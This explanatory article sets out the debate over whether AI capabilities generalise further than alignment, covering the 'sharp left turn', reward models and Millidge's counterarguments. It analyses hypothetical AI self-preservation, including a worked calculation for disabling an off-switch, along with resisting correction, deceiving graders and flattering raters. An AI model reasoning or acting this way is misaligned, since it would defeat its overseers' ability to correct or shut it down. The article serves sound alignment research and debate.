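# Do an AI's capabilities generalise further than its alignment? Judging outcomes and steering the world

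## What the claim says and what it compares

AI alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what people want them to pursue. They distinguish a system's capability from its alignment. Capability is what the system can bring about when it tries, across the tasks and settings it may meet. Alignment is how well the system's goals and conduct match what its developers or users intend. A system can be very capable but poorly aligned.

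In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, argued that once an AI system becomes powerful enough for its abilities to extend far beyond its training, its alignment will not extend with them. Nate Soares, also at MIRI, restated the argument the same year and called it the "sharp left turn". Other researchers, including Beren Millidge, expect alignment to generalise further than capabilities, because they think judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about.

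### How training shapes a language model

The dispute today centres on large language models, which developers build in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, they train a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, on a vast body of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. A loss function then measures its error. If the network gave the true next token a probability of p, the loss is −ln p, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. An algorithm called gradient descent adjusts all the network's numbers slightly to lower the loss. After trillions of tokens, the network has learned grammar, facts, some reasoning and a good deal about what people approve of, because all of these help to predict what people write. At this point it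 can continue text well but does not yet reliably do what a user asks.

Later stages of training shape how the model behaves. Developers usually train it to imitate examples of good answers first, then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, human raters pick the better of two answers to the same request. The developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers. In the usual formula, if two answers score a and b, the probability that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(a−b)), so an answer that scores one point higher has about a 73% chance of being preferred. The language model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, generally with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point. For mathematics and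 programming, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the code passes its tests.

In this vocabulary, the language model is the policy, the part that chooses outputs or actions. Its actions are the tokens it produces, which may include commands to other software. The reward model is a separate network that usually has no role after training. It can therefore score answers accurately even where the policy has learned something other than what the scores were meant to teach.

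Generalisation is how far behaviour learned in training carries over to situations not seen in training. A distribution shift is a change in the kind of situation a system faces between training and use. A customer-service model trained on English refund requests faces a small shift when a request arrives in Finnish, and a much larger one if its owner gives it control of the company's bank account. With that control, the model may get the payments wrong, which is a failure of capability. It may also handle them expertly but for a purpose nobody intended, which is the kind of failure that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

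### The claim and its condition

*AGI Ruin* lists reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, to kill everyone. The dispute stems from the last sentence of item 21: "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." People who quote it tend to drop the condition that begins with "once". With that condition, the claim doesn't apply to systems of modest ability, and it is compatible with the possibility that good behaviour may carry over to many new settings before capabilities start to generalise far.

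It is less clear how much ability triggers the condition. In item 22 Yudkowsky repeats the conclusion with a looser trigger, "once they start to generalize at all". By that wording, current models would be fair tests, because they already do many things no one specifically trained them to do. The wording of item 21 suggests a higher threshold. His standard example of generalising far is a system that can design nanotechnology, a task that no developer could let a system practise through a million failed runs.

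The same example explains why he thinks a large distribution shift is unavoidable. Developers cannot run a lethally dangerous system, observe whether it kills its operators and correct it afterwards. They have to do their alignment training where mistakes are survivable, then rely on it in situations where a mistake could kill them. The great task is also outside the training set because attempts at it would take too many resources. Yudkowsky adds that a rise in intelligence is itself a drastic shift, even if the system's surroundings stay the same, because it opens up options, both in the world and in the system's own thinking, that a weaker system never had.

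The standard of alignment here is low. Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and Soares adopts the same threshold. So it doesn't answer either of them to object that no system could match human values perfectly, or that people disagree about what those values are.

Soares expects that some team will eventually have an AI that generalises well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, without explicit training for its most skilled feats. He predicts that its alignment will turn out to be shallow at the same time. He illustrates this with an imaginary company, OpenMind, whose staff train AI systems in video games and simulations to pursue objectives described in English. They train the systems to let certain characters remove them from a game, to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, and to give correct answers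 to moral dilemmas. This works, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the system's abilities suddenly improve. Its training not to persuade itself that bad situations are unlikely still holds, but its training to accept shutdown fails, and it begins to resist and, where useful, to deceive. The story is invented and proves nothing, but it makes the prediction specific: a system that becomes much more capable will keep what it learned about thinking accurately but not what it learned about deference. Soares's reason is that training pushes every capable system towards good reasoning but pushes none towards the goals its makers prefer.

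When Soares writes about a "sharp left turn", he has in mind intelligence general enough to be dangerous, of the sort that humans have and chimpanzees lack. Some readers have taken the name to mean recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself into a better AI, which then does the same. Soares says this is one way the turn could happen, but not what he means, and he points out that humans far outstrip other animals without being able to redesign their own minds.

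*Sharp Left Turn*, a later review of Soares's essay, argues that the essay describes a mechanism by which alignment breaks while capabilities spread, rather than summarising experience so far. The reviewer suggests that early in training, a network may be a loose collection of heuristics that together pursue roughly the right thing. Training favours whatever performs better, so a more coherent, more goal-directed arrangement may replace the collection, and nothing in the training signal requires the new arrangement to keep the old goals. The reviewer admits to not understanding the problem well, offers this as an intuition and reports no measurements.

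### The claims inside the sharp left turn

Alignment researchers who set out to make the argument more concrete split it into three claims, and added two optional versions of the first.

| Claim | Content | Does the comparison between capability and alignment need it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An AI system performs well in new domains that its training did not target, with no tuning for them | Yes |
| 1a (optional) | Its abilities in different domains all generalise at the same time | No |
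| 1b (optional) | They do so in a discrete jump and not by continuous growth | No |
| 2 | Alignment techniques that worked earlier fail during this transition | Yes |
| 3 | Humans cannot prevent the transition or align the system through it | No, though the forecast of catastrophe does |

Claim 1 is necessary because nobody is going to train a system directly to disempower humanity. If a system ever becomes good at that, the skill will have come from training for something else.

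The optional versions raise the danger, but the argument doesn't depend on them. Suppose that an AI becomes expert in chemistry two years before it becomes expert in persuasion, and that both abilities grow smoothly. Its alignment could still fall behind in each. Smooth growth does make claim 3 less plausible. That claim can come true if people fail to notice the transition, because it is too fast or they are not paying attention, or if they notice but cannot make enough progress on alignment in time. Slow, uneven growth gives them early failures to study. Someone who no longer assumes a jump can therefore still make the comparison, but has a weaker case for doom. A jump could still occur during steady progress. If many skills depend on a single missing one, such as a model's understanding that it is an AI in training and of how its developers will use it, they may all become effective once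 the model acquires it.

The strong version of claim 2 is that the old techniques stop working and developers need qualitatively different ones. The weak version is only that the techniques fall short in some respect on more powerful systems, for instance because tools for inspecting a model's internal workings miss deceptive reasoning. One of the researchers who proposed the breakdown later judged that the more widely shared accounts of AI risk probably need only claims 1 and 3 and the weak version of claim 2. Much of the worry about advanced AI would therefore remain even if the sharp left turn were refuted.

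### Three things that go by the name of alignment

People arguing over this claim have often misunderstood each other because they have used "alignment" variously to mean knowledge, judgement and motivation. The example of an assistant that keeps a company's accounts illustrates all three.

Suppose someone asks an AI whether a firm may record sales that never took place to reach a quarterly target. The AI answers that this is fraud and explains who gets hurt. Its answer shows value knowledge, the ability to say or predict what people would approve of. Someone then gives it another firm's ledger, and it marks the invented sales. This is judging, which means scoring an outcome, plan or answer as good or bad. Finally, the AI is in charge of its own firm's ledger. The quarter closes in two days, the target is out of reach, and no auditor is likely to look. Whether the AI invents a sale depends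 on the goals that drive its policy.

Any of these can be present without the others. The assistant may know that fraud is wrong and still miss the invented sales in a 40,000-line ledger. It may catch every invented sale and still commit the same fraud, as a corrupt human auditor might. An assistant that would never knowingly invent a sale may pass on someone else's because it is bad at judging ledgers.

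The claim in *AGI Ruin* is about an AI's goals and the conduct that follows from them. Yudkowsky explicitly sets aside the task of getting an AI to argue well about moral dilemmas. Soares grants that a language model can learn to answer moral questions as well as any other kind, and thinks this is little evidence either way about how hard alignment is. So a finding that models understand human values very well, even far outside their training, is compatible with what both of them say. It would count against them only with a further argument that this knowledge ends up governing what the system does.

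Judging is more closely connected to the dispute, because developers rely largely on a judge to shape a policy. If reward models stayed accurate in unfamiliar situations, developers would have a better tool for training the right goals. They would still have to show that the policy had learned those goals.

### Two readings of "generalise further"

The other half of the slogan is also ambiguous, as an exchange in October 2023 showed. Ajeya Cotra had advertised jobs in technical AI safety at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy in a post called *New roles on my team*. An independent alignment researcher commented that they were reluctant to apply, partly because it seemed clear to them that capabilities generalise further than alignment and the foundation's leadership might not agree. When someone asked what the phrase meant, the researcher gave two long explanations. The questioner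 replied that the slogan had sounded like one claim and the explanations supported a different one.

On the first reading, training gives a system both skills and good dispositions, but the skills generalise further. The system still has accurate beliefs and useful strategies in settings where it is no longer honest or kind. On the second reading, training on many tasks with human feedback gives a system general skills but never the intended dispositions. It acquires other dispositions that lead to equally good scores in training. The questioner proposed the second reading as the intended meaning, and the researcher agreed, adding that alignment properties did not seem "convergent or universal in any way".

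An assistant might seem honest in office work but stop telling the truth when it starts to run a laboratory. On the first reading, it was disposed to tell the truth in office work, and that disposition broke down in the laboratory. On the second, it was only ever disposed to say things its raters would accept, which produced the same behaviour as honesty while the raters could check every answer. On this reading, the move to the laboratory exposed the assistant's disposition without changing it.

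The original texts lean towards the second reading without committing to it. Soares writes that a system's alignment properties will be "revealed to be shallow", which suggests that they were never what they appeared to be. In the same sentence he writes that they will fail to generalise, which suggests that there was some alignment to carry over. Yudkowsky describes systems that match the training objective on a limited range of test cases and depart from it on a wider range. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a more recent essay written at the company Goodfire AI, goes furthest towards the second reading. It argues that the trouble begins before any distribution shift, because a truly aligned system would not tell its graders everything they wanted to hear, so graders who fail to recognise aligned behaviour will select against it on the training tasks themselves. One of its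 examples is feedback that rewards agreeableness more than sincerity. A failure of that kind is closer to never having learned alignment than to failing to generalise it.

The two readings call for different remedies and different tests. If a model has good dispositions that fail in unfamiliar settings, training in a wider range of settings ought to extend them. If it has instead learned a substitute that only resembles them, more training of the same kind will reinforce the substitute, and developers need situations in which the substitute and the real disposition lead to different behaviour. An assistant that stays honest in an unfamiliar field is evidence against the first reading, but it is evidence against the second only if a lie would have gone undetected and earned a better score.

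Under either reading, "further" can't mean a simple distance, because capability and alignment have no common scale. Let C be the set of situations in which a system can bring about large effects, and A the set in which its goals and conduct match what people intend. The danger lies in the situations that are in C but not in A. A few of these could remain even if alignment held in far more situations than capability does, including all those where the system is too weak to do harm. Yudkowsky and Soares need these dangerous situations to exist and to matter. Their critics' case is reassuring only if A covers the part of C where a failure could not be undone, which a higher average score for alignment would not guarantee.

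## The case that capabilities generalise further

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to gain power over many situations in which their goals are not the intended ones. They and others who share this expectation support it with arguments about how training works, analogies with arithmetic or with animals, and predictions about systems that nobody has built. If one of these reasons is wrong, the others may still hold.

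### Errors that the world corrects

Suppose an AI schedules deliveries. If it believes that a closed road is open, the lorry arrives late, whatever the AI is trying to achieve. If it never learns about road closures, lorries keep arriving late, which gives gradient descent a steady error to reduce. Now suppose that its developers wanted it to get goods to customers on time, but it learned to make the delivery records look punctual instead. As long as dispatchers check every record against the customer's receipt, both goals lead to the same behaviour and the same score, so gradient descent does not correct the AI's goal.

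Yudkowsky argues more generally that questions about what the environment is like, and which actions would change it in a given way, have something like a single answer, and that even a simple training process pushes a system towards it. When a system has a wrong belief, "reality hits back". Goals have no such single answer, because many different goals are internally consistent and a system could reflect on any of them and still endorse it. Nothing in the world penalises a goal that fits the training cases but departs from the intended one elsewhere.

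The argument has two premises. The first is that false beliefs and bad plans lead to visibly worse results in almost every setting, including new ones. The second is that training penalises a wrong goal only where it leads to different behaviour from the intended goal and someone notices. If both are true, training corrects a system's skills more thoroughly than its goals, and the skills will generalise better to new settings.

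One objection is that developers also train on human preferences, so goals get corrected too. Defenders of the argument reply that these corrections come from a loss function, which may not capture what people want. Yudkowsky adds that human raters make predictable errors, so a system that predicts their ratings perfectly has learned the errors too. Suppose that raters choose a confident answer over an equally good cautious one 60% of the time. A reward model trained on these choices with the usual formula will score the confident answer about 0.4 points higher. A million more ratings would average out random mistakes but would not remove this gap, because the raters share the bias.

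The argument's premises fit current training methods, but how much it proves depends on which cases developers can check. If they can build a test in which honest and dishonest record-keeping lead to different scores, they can correct the delivery system's goal much as they would correct its beliefs about roads. Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on there being important cases that developers cannot build or cannot grade. Some alignment researchers doubt that people can reliably notice failures such as dishonest record-keeping, even in hindsight.

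### The same skills can serve any goal

Soares argues that very different training tasks all teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully. He compares these lessons to the laws of arithmetic. Pooling four bags of apples and dividing them between two people relies on the same rules as any other addition and division, so enough practice on such problems teaches the general rules. He calls general skill an "attractor well", meaning that systems end up there from many starting places. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, which also makes the pessimistic case, gives human brains as an example of this generality, since they can do astrophysics although evolution never selected them for it.

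The well has what Soares calls a "free parameter", which is whatever the system is trying to achieve. A standard formula from decision theory makes this more exact. An agent can score an action a by summing p(o | a) × u(o) over every possible outcome o, where p is the probability that the action leads to the outcome and u is how much the agent wants it. Evidence can show that an estimate of p is wrong, but not that u is wrong. A system that wants to cure a disease and a system that wants to raise its owner's share price both need to know whether a drug works, and the same training would make both better at finding out. Some researchers guess that this kind of calculation is the common core of general intelligence, though that remains speculation.

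It follows that capable systems should come to resemble one another in skill but not in purpose. Their goals would depend on where training began and on details of its course that developers don't yet understand well. Training might still be able to set those goals, however. In a follow-up essay, Soares paraphrases an objection along these lines from Vivek Hebbar. If developers could accurately judge how good an action's consequences are, every training update would push the system slightly towards the right goals as well as towards greater skill. Enough training would then make it both capable and aligned.

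Soares replies that Hebbar assumes all of a system's gains in ability come from training. He expects many to come from elsewhere, just as much of what modern humans can do is stored in culture and textbooks rather than in genes. Vika, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, suggest how this might happen. A system could write notes to itself, search for the instructions that make it perform best, or set up other AI systems to work for it. Its abilities would then grow through its own efforts rather than through gradient descent, so developers could not rely on gradient descent to correct its goals along the way.

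Here the case depends on a prediction about where capability gains will come from. Soares says that people who expect them to come from training are assuming the hard problem away, but his own view that they will come from elsewhere is also an assumption. If most gains continued to come from training with accurate feedback on goals, he would have no answer to Hebbar's objection.

*Sharp Left Turn* suggests that gradient descent could itself replace a system's goals. If one component of the network is slightly better than the rest at pursuing goals, each update may make the whole network a little more like that component, which may have different goals. *Sharp Left Turn* also considers a faster change, like "grokking", in which a network that has long relied on a makeshift solution switches to a general one.

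### Simple skills and complicated values

The description length of something is the number of bits in its shortest complete description. Learning methods often favour solutions with short descriptions. In an idealised version, a solution that takes L bits to describe starts with a weight of 2^−L, so a solution that takes 20 more bits to describe than another starts with about a millionth of the weight. Neural network training also favours short descriptions, but more loosely.

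If the rules of good reasoning take fewer bits to specify than either human values or "do what your operators mean", a search that favours simplicity will find a good approximation of general intelligence before it finds a good approximation of either kind of alignment. Yudkowsky believes that general intelligence has a relatively simple core, since otherwise humans would have only a collection of special-purpose tricks and could not have walked on the Moon. He sees no comparable core for alignment. A related argument is that relatively simple laws are enough to predict and control much of the physical world, while nobody has found a comparably simple account of what humans value or how they work out what is good.

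Yudkowsky distinguishes two kinds of AI that developers might try to build. The first wants exactly what humanity would want on fuller reflection, so nobody needs to be able to stop it. He thinks this goal is far too complicated to instil at the first attempt. The second wants something else but is corrigible, meaning that it accepts being corrected, changed or shut down. He thinks this is somewhat less hopeless, and his main objection is that corrigibility conflicts with skilled planning, rather than that it is too complicated.

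Nobody has measured any of these lengths, so the premises are conjectures. The comparison also depends on what the system already knows. A network trained on human writing has a detailed model of what people approve of, and a goal that refers to this model might take few extra bits to describe.

Soares's own argument can hold without the description-length argument. He discusses an AI whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond is carbon atoms bonded in a particular lattice, which is far easier to define than truth or human welfare. Yet he thinks nobody knows how to train an AI that would still want diamond after its abilities had generalised far. A simple goal is easier to state, but developers still need a way to make a system adopt it and a way to find out which goal it has adopted.

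### Correction as an obstacle

Most goals give a capable planner a reason to keep itself running because, in Yudkowsky's words, "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". For example, an AI might value finishing its task at 10 and failing at 0, with a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 8. If it can disable the switch at a loss of 0.5, it can expect 9.5. This reasoning doesn't depend on what the task is.

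Developers might try to fix this by making the AI value shutdown too. If they set that value at 12, the AI has a reason to provoke its operators into shutting it down. If they set it at exactly 10, the AI has no reason to resist shutdown, but also none to keep the switch working. Yudkowsky reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would allow shutdown without seeking it.

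In this argument, skill works against alignment, whereas in the free-parameter argument it only leaves the goal undetermined. Plans that succeed in difficult domains have to anticipate obstacles and get round them. People who try to stop a system or change its goal are obstacles to that goal. The better a system plans, the more reliably it will find ways round them, unless something else in its goals prevents it. Yudkowsky likens training for corrigibility to training a system on arithmetic until it has grasped the general rules, then requiring it to answer 555 to 222 + 222. Developers might get the exception to hold on a particular set of problems, but he thinks the general rules would almost certainly override it on unfamiliar ones.

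Soares uses a task of Yudkowsky's to bring the requirements together. An AI has to put two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular level on a plate, then do nothing else. Copying a strawberry cell by cell takes great ability. If the AI does this rather than something else, that shows its developers can direct that ability. If it then stops, it must be corrigible or very well aligned with a subtle human idea of what it means to do nothing.

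The calculation about the switch is a valid argument for any system that scores outcomes and chooses the plan with the highest expected score. The claim that training will produce such systems is a prediction. The analogy with arithmetic favours the pessimists, because 222 plus 222 is 444 whatever anyone wants, while accepting shutdown is a mistake only for an agent with goals that shutdown would frustrate. An AI that cared most about leaving its operators in control would have no reason to disable the switch. But developers who give this reply would have to explain how they had given the AI that priority and how it would last.

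Soares thinks the danger extends to work people very much want an AI to do. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, a summary of messages exchanged in late 2022, reports his view that training an AI to do research that makes a real difference, including alignment research, would be dangerous by default. If he is right, developers cannot safely leave the alignment problem for a more capable AI to solve.

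### Why early success could mislead

These mechanisms explain why the staff of OpenMind, Soares's imaginary company, could get good results from every test and still be wrong. When their systems learned to accept removal from a game, they had no real means of preventing it, so the habit barely interfered with their goals. After the systems become more capable, accurate thinking still helps them achieve their goals, so they keep it, but accepting shutdown now gets in the way.

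Yudkowsky doubts that it would help much for developers to test for this by giving a weak system a pretend chance to escape. He expects an AI to weigh the real option of overpowering its creators only when it is confident of succeeding. He thinks training against a toy version would produce fixes that stop working once the system is thinking very different thoughts.

Soares predicts that scores on many measures of alignment will improve before the transition and give developers a false sense of security. He draws a comparison with chimpanzees, which follow human cues more easily than squirrels do. He doesn't think this is a reason to expect a chimpanzee with greatly enhanced intelligence to be any readier than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger and eat purely for the sake of its genes. The comparison illustrates the difference between learning from people and sharing their purposes,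 but it isn't evidence about neural networks. Good test results on weak systems are also to be expected whether Soares is right or wrong. He acknowledges that sceptics of his model are liable to remain sceptical until it is too late, which he calls inconvenient.

### Why the intended goal may not score best

The arguments so far mostly concern what happens after a system leaves its training environment. In the Goodfire AI essay *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (August 2026), Lucius Bushnaq, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, traces part of the problem to training itself. A training environment is almost never quite what its designers think it is, because labels contain errors, code has bugs, and systems find strategies that nobody considered. Bushnaq argues that skills survive such mistakes much better than goals do.

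Developers can design a training task badly and still end up with a more able model, because general ability lowers the loss on a great many tasks. If they want a model to memorise weather data but accidentally train it on the Spanish Wikipedia, it will do badly on the weather but will probably know more and be smarter than before. If a video game is much harder than they intended because the model can send only one token of instructions per frame, the model may learn the game slowly but still get better at keeping track of a long sequence of events. A model that cheats on a task also gains skill if the cheating is difficult.

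Goals have no such margin for error. Bushnaq imagines a model with something like human empathy. While solving calculus problems, it spends some of its reasoning on whether this is the best way to do good, or whether its overseers think well of it. A second model has a strange goal that happens to let it concentrate fully through ten million problems in a row. The second model scores slightly better, so training favours its goal, and developers who wanted empathy would have unintentionally selected against it. Bushnaq expects such effects to become harder to foresee as training relies more on long, open-ended tasks, because developers will be less able to guess how a system with a given goal would behave in them.

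The simplest program that fits a large body of data will contain a good description of the world, because the world is in some sense simple. But Bushnaq also thinks that the simplest program that fits examples of good conduct usually will not contain good values, because a system with those values would not get the best score. On his view, the main problem is not that the model has misunderstood its supervisors.

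An earlier draft of the essay also argued that tests measure capabilities more reliably than alignment. A system that does well on hard, reliably checked mathematics problems has to be good at mathematics, and even one that defeats a good checker has to be clever. But a capable system can do well on an alignment test by lying, because it can understand what the testers want without caring about it.

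Bushnaq supports his argument with reasoning and invented examples, not experiments. It is strongest where the wrong goal brings a large advantage, such as the higher ratings a model might earn by flattering its raters, and weaker where the advantage is small. If a model loses three steps in every ten thousand to empathy, training may end long before such a small handicap has any effect. Training also starts from a network that already has dispositions, and it does not search every possible goal for the one that scores best.

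### Agents repair their skills but not their goals

Bushnaq's other main argument is about what a system does about its own faults. Suppose a model learned from a misleading pattern in its training data that answers to logarithm problems nearly always begin with the digit 2. It also learned the correct method, which it needs for the remaining digits.

Suppose the model needs the natural logarithm of 30, which is about 3.40, and writes 2.40. If it checks the result by raising e to that power, it gets about 11 instead of 30. If it skips the check, the error may appear later, when its program for modelling a suspension bridge in a storm gives absurd results. The model then looks for the cause, finds the bad logarithm and disregards its first guess the next time. No trainer has to step in, because the error interferes with the model's own goal of getting the bridge calculation to work.

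Now suppose developers try to train the model to value niceness, but their raters sometimes give better scores to flattery. The model ends up valuing both doing things that seem nice and making people psychologically dependent on it. Later it observes its own behaviour and notices the second desire.

It is not clear what would make the model treat this desire as a mistake. The desire doesn't make a program crash or a bridge collapse, so the model can evaluate it only against the other things it currently wants. It might get rid of the desire, but it might instead decide that it dislikes being nice, or merge niceness and flattery into a new trait that leads to quite different behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Reflection could make the model's goals more consistent without bringing them closer to what its developers intended.

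A model can check its logarithms against physics and logic at any time, whether or not anyone is supervising. The standard for its goals, however, is what its developers wanted, which affects the model only through the training they give it or through any desire it has to meet that standard. Bushnaq accepts that a model could have such a desire and could then correct its other goals. But developers would first have to instil this desire cleanly enough for it to dominate the model's decisions, which is itself an alignment problem.

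This argument applies even to an AI that can't redesign itself, because a model can find and fix mistakes during an ordinary task. Bushnaq's conclusion covers only what happens by default. A mostly kind model might well decide to drop its wish to make people dependent, but he claims that nothing outside the model pushes it towards that decision, whereas something outside it constantly pushes it towards getting logarithms right.

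### Money, data and shallow techniques

In 2022, an alignment researcher collected arguments on both sides and listed nine in favour of the claim. Several are versions of the arguments above. Others include the analogy with human evolution and experiments in which AI systems kept their skills in a new setting but pursued the wrong goal, though the researcher considered those experiments only weak support.

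Another argument is economic. While systems are still fairly weak, companies can earn more by making them more capable than by working on alignment. Data about the world is also cheaper and more plentiful than data about human preferences, which people have to supply. Developers will therefore put much more effort into capabilities. This wouldn't matter if alignment were far easier to advance. If an hour of work on alignment brought ten times as much progress as an hour on capabilities, a tenth of the hours would be enough. The argument is a forecast about companies, not about how neural networks generalise, so a change in funding or regulation could undermine it.

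The last argument on the list is that present alignment techniques are shallow. Researchers have no principled understanding of why the techniques work, and cannot refine them on very powerful systems until those systems exist. The list also includes the prediction that if an advance in general reasoning suddenly makes an AI much better at subjects such as bioengineering and psychology, it will probably also make the AI better at understanding and deceiving its training process. The techniques would then face their hardest test when failure was most dangerous.

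## The case that alignment generalises further

The opposing case starts from the reward model. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives a recipe for training chat models with freely available data. The team could not afford to have people rate every new answer, so they trained a reward model on existing collections of human choices and used its scores instead. Other researchers had already found that this improves a policy, even when the reward model has no information about people's preferences beyond the choices in the original data. Dong and colleagues conjectured that this happens because "the reward model (discriminator) usually generalizes better than the policy (generator)".

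Beren Millidge discussed that remark in May 2024 because it suggests the reverse of what Yudkowsky and Soares predict. He gave five reasons to think that judging outcomes is easier than steering towards them and will therefore generalise further.

### A small judge on a large model

Millidge begins by observing that reward models are often much smaller and easier to train than the models they help to train. He describes them as a simple layer on top of a capable network. The network turns a request and an answer into a list of numbers, h. The added layer multiplies each number by a learned weight and sums the results to get the score, w · h. If the list has 4,096 entries, the layer has about 4,000 weights, while the network beneath it has billions. Developers seldom put much effort into this layer, yet it works. Millidge adds that language models distinguish ethical from unethical conduct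 about as well as people do, which is unsurprising given the text they are trained on.

If he is right, a capable model has already learned most of what a judge needs to know, and learning to score outcomes takes little further training. This claim concerns judgment and knowledge of values, and leaves open which goals the policy pursues.

The whole judge is large even if the added layer is small, because it includes the network underneath. Dong and colleagues built theirs from a language model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), replacing only its last layer. *G-Core* (2025), which presents software for this kind of training, describes this design as the usual one. It adds that developers can instead use a judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a score, which can improve the results. A judge built from a language model relies on that model's understanding, and will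 probably go wrong where that understanding does.

Experiments with judges that really are small support Millidge better. Dong and colleagues cite a reward model with 0.4 billion parameters that gave useful training signals to a much larger policy. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports a similar result with a 1.8-billion-parameter reward model and an 8-billion-parameter policy. Training with this reward model raised the policy's score on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model answers ordinary requests, from 23.73 to 50.19. A 72-billion-parameter reward model, trained differently, raised it only to 41.16. A 7-billion-parameter version of the small reward model raised it to 72.30, so size still helped within one design. These results on everyday requests don't show how any of the judges would score plans unlike those in their training data.

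*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) had earlier compared a policy directly with a judge, the reward model, on pairs of answers held out of training. The reward model gave the better answer a higher score more often than the policy gave it a higher average probability. But nobody had trained the policy's probabilities to serve as ratings, and the researchers thought the gap might only mean that their training method could be improved. Reward models also do much worse on hard comparisons. The main reward model of Dong and colleagues picked the better answer in 99.4% of the ordinary chat pairs in a standard test, but in only 65.1% of the difficult ones, where guessing would get 50%.

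Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, investigated why training through a reward model works so well. In principle, a reward model can only lose information from the human choices that developers fit it to, so fitting the policy directly to those choices ought to work at least as well. Their best-supported explanation is close to Millidge's. Some problems have a generation-verification gap, meaning a system can check answers better than it can produce them. On these problems, a good judge is simpler than a good policy, and so easier to learn from the data. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among the policies that a simple judge would rate highly. This is the best evidence for Millidge's first argument, but it covers only problems with such a gap.

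### Caution when the judge is unsure

A judge that doesn't know whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad. Millidge thinks a system that does this will generally be fine. Ignorance is a bigger problem for steering, because an agent has to explore to find out what works and guard against the particular surprises that would ruin its plan.

Suppose a judge estimates that a familiar plan is worth 6, give or take 1, and that a strange new plan is worth 9, give or take 5. A cautious rule might subtract the margin of error, which leaves 5 for the familiar plan and 4 for the new one. The system then picks the familiar plan, so a large error in the judge's estimate of the new plan does no harm.

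With such a rule, a judge would only have to recognise where it might be wrong, rather than be accurate everywhere. The argument also applies to how a system acts, since a system that followed the rule would avoid situations where nobody had tested its values, which are the kind Yudkowsky and Soares worry about.

The rule fails if the judge's score is wrong but its uncertainty is small. If it had scored the new plan 9, give or take 1, the system would have chosen it. Caution can also lead the system to reject unfamiliar plans that are good. Millidge accepts that caution is often not the best approach for an agent that needs to explore, but thinks it is sensible for AGI, because nobody wants AGI to explore unfamiliar values much. The loss would be greatest in the work for which people most want a powerful AI, such as inventing new medicines, because good results there are unfamiliar too.

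### Checking and finding

Checking that 53 × 59 = 3,127 takes one multiplication. Finding those factors from 3,127 alone, by trying the primes in order, takes sixteen attempts. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has many results in which checking a solution takes far fewer steps than finding one. Millidge thinks the same is true of outcomes in the world. People can usually tell whether a hypothetical situation would be good, but finding a way to bring it about is much harder.

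If so, people could supervise an AI whose work they could not do themselves. The argument is most convincing when the judge sees the finished outcome, but developers often have to judge a plan before anyone carries it out. To approve a plan for a new pesticide, they would have to predict what the chemical will do to rivers and insects, and the difficulty of predicting this is a large part of why good pesticides are hard to find.

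### Evidence from people

Millidge sees the same pattern in human life. He thinks almost all problems come from not knowing what one wants or from being unable to get it, and very few from mistaking a bad situation for a good one. Far more people can criticise a government than could run one well. If judging is generally easier than doing, human feedback should remain reliable even on tasks that people can't do themselves.

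But if people often don't know what they want, it is unclear what their feedback would teach an AI. In a 2022 debate about training on human feedback, one alignment researcher objected that people's stated preferences differ from their preferences in hindsight, that neither matches how happy they say they are at the time or what they choose, and that all of these change. Another researcher replied that people are inconsistent mainly in borderline cases, where a mistake would not be catastrophic, and that they would reliably say they don't want to be killed if they understood what a plan would lead to. The reply depends on that understanding, but it is a good answer to Yudkowsky and Soares in particular, because their standard of alignment is avoiding mass death, and a judge could meet it while getting many finer questions wrong.

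Millidge's last argument is that small children know what they want and can tell when things are not going their way, even in new situations, long before they can do much about it. Millidge concludes that a sense of value develops earlier and more robustly than the ability to steer the world. If AI systems develop in the same order, they will have sound judgement while they are still too weak to do much damage.

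However, the child knows her own wishes, while an aligned AI has to act on other people's, which small children often don't do. An AI with the wrong goals might also know from early on what it wanted. So the comparison supports the claim that the ability to judge outcomes comes before the ability to achieve them, but not that the AI will judge outcomes as its developer intended.

### Values from pretraining, and stronger agents

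All five arguments rest on a view about where values come from. Yudkowsky thinks human values are too complicated to instil at the first attempt. Millidge thinks they are relatively simple to compute, and that a network learns them mostly as a by-product of learning about the world, because people write about them constantly. He thinks acting coherently over a long time in a messy environment is fundamentally harder.

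To support this, he pointed to the struggles of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps. That was reasonable in 2024, but agents have improved a lot since. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that an agent completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, a model from 2023. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is about the most METR's tasks can measure. Judging may still be easier than steering, but the weakness of agents is no longer a good reason to think so.

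### Pointing to what the model already knows

The researcher who collected nine arguments for the pessimistic claim in 2022 also listed seven against it. One is that a capable system needs a great deal of knowledge, but alignment needs only a pointer to a concept the system already has, such as what its operators mean. As the system learns more, its concept of what they mean improves, and so does a goal that refers to that concept.

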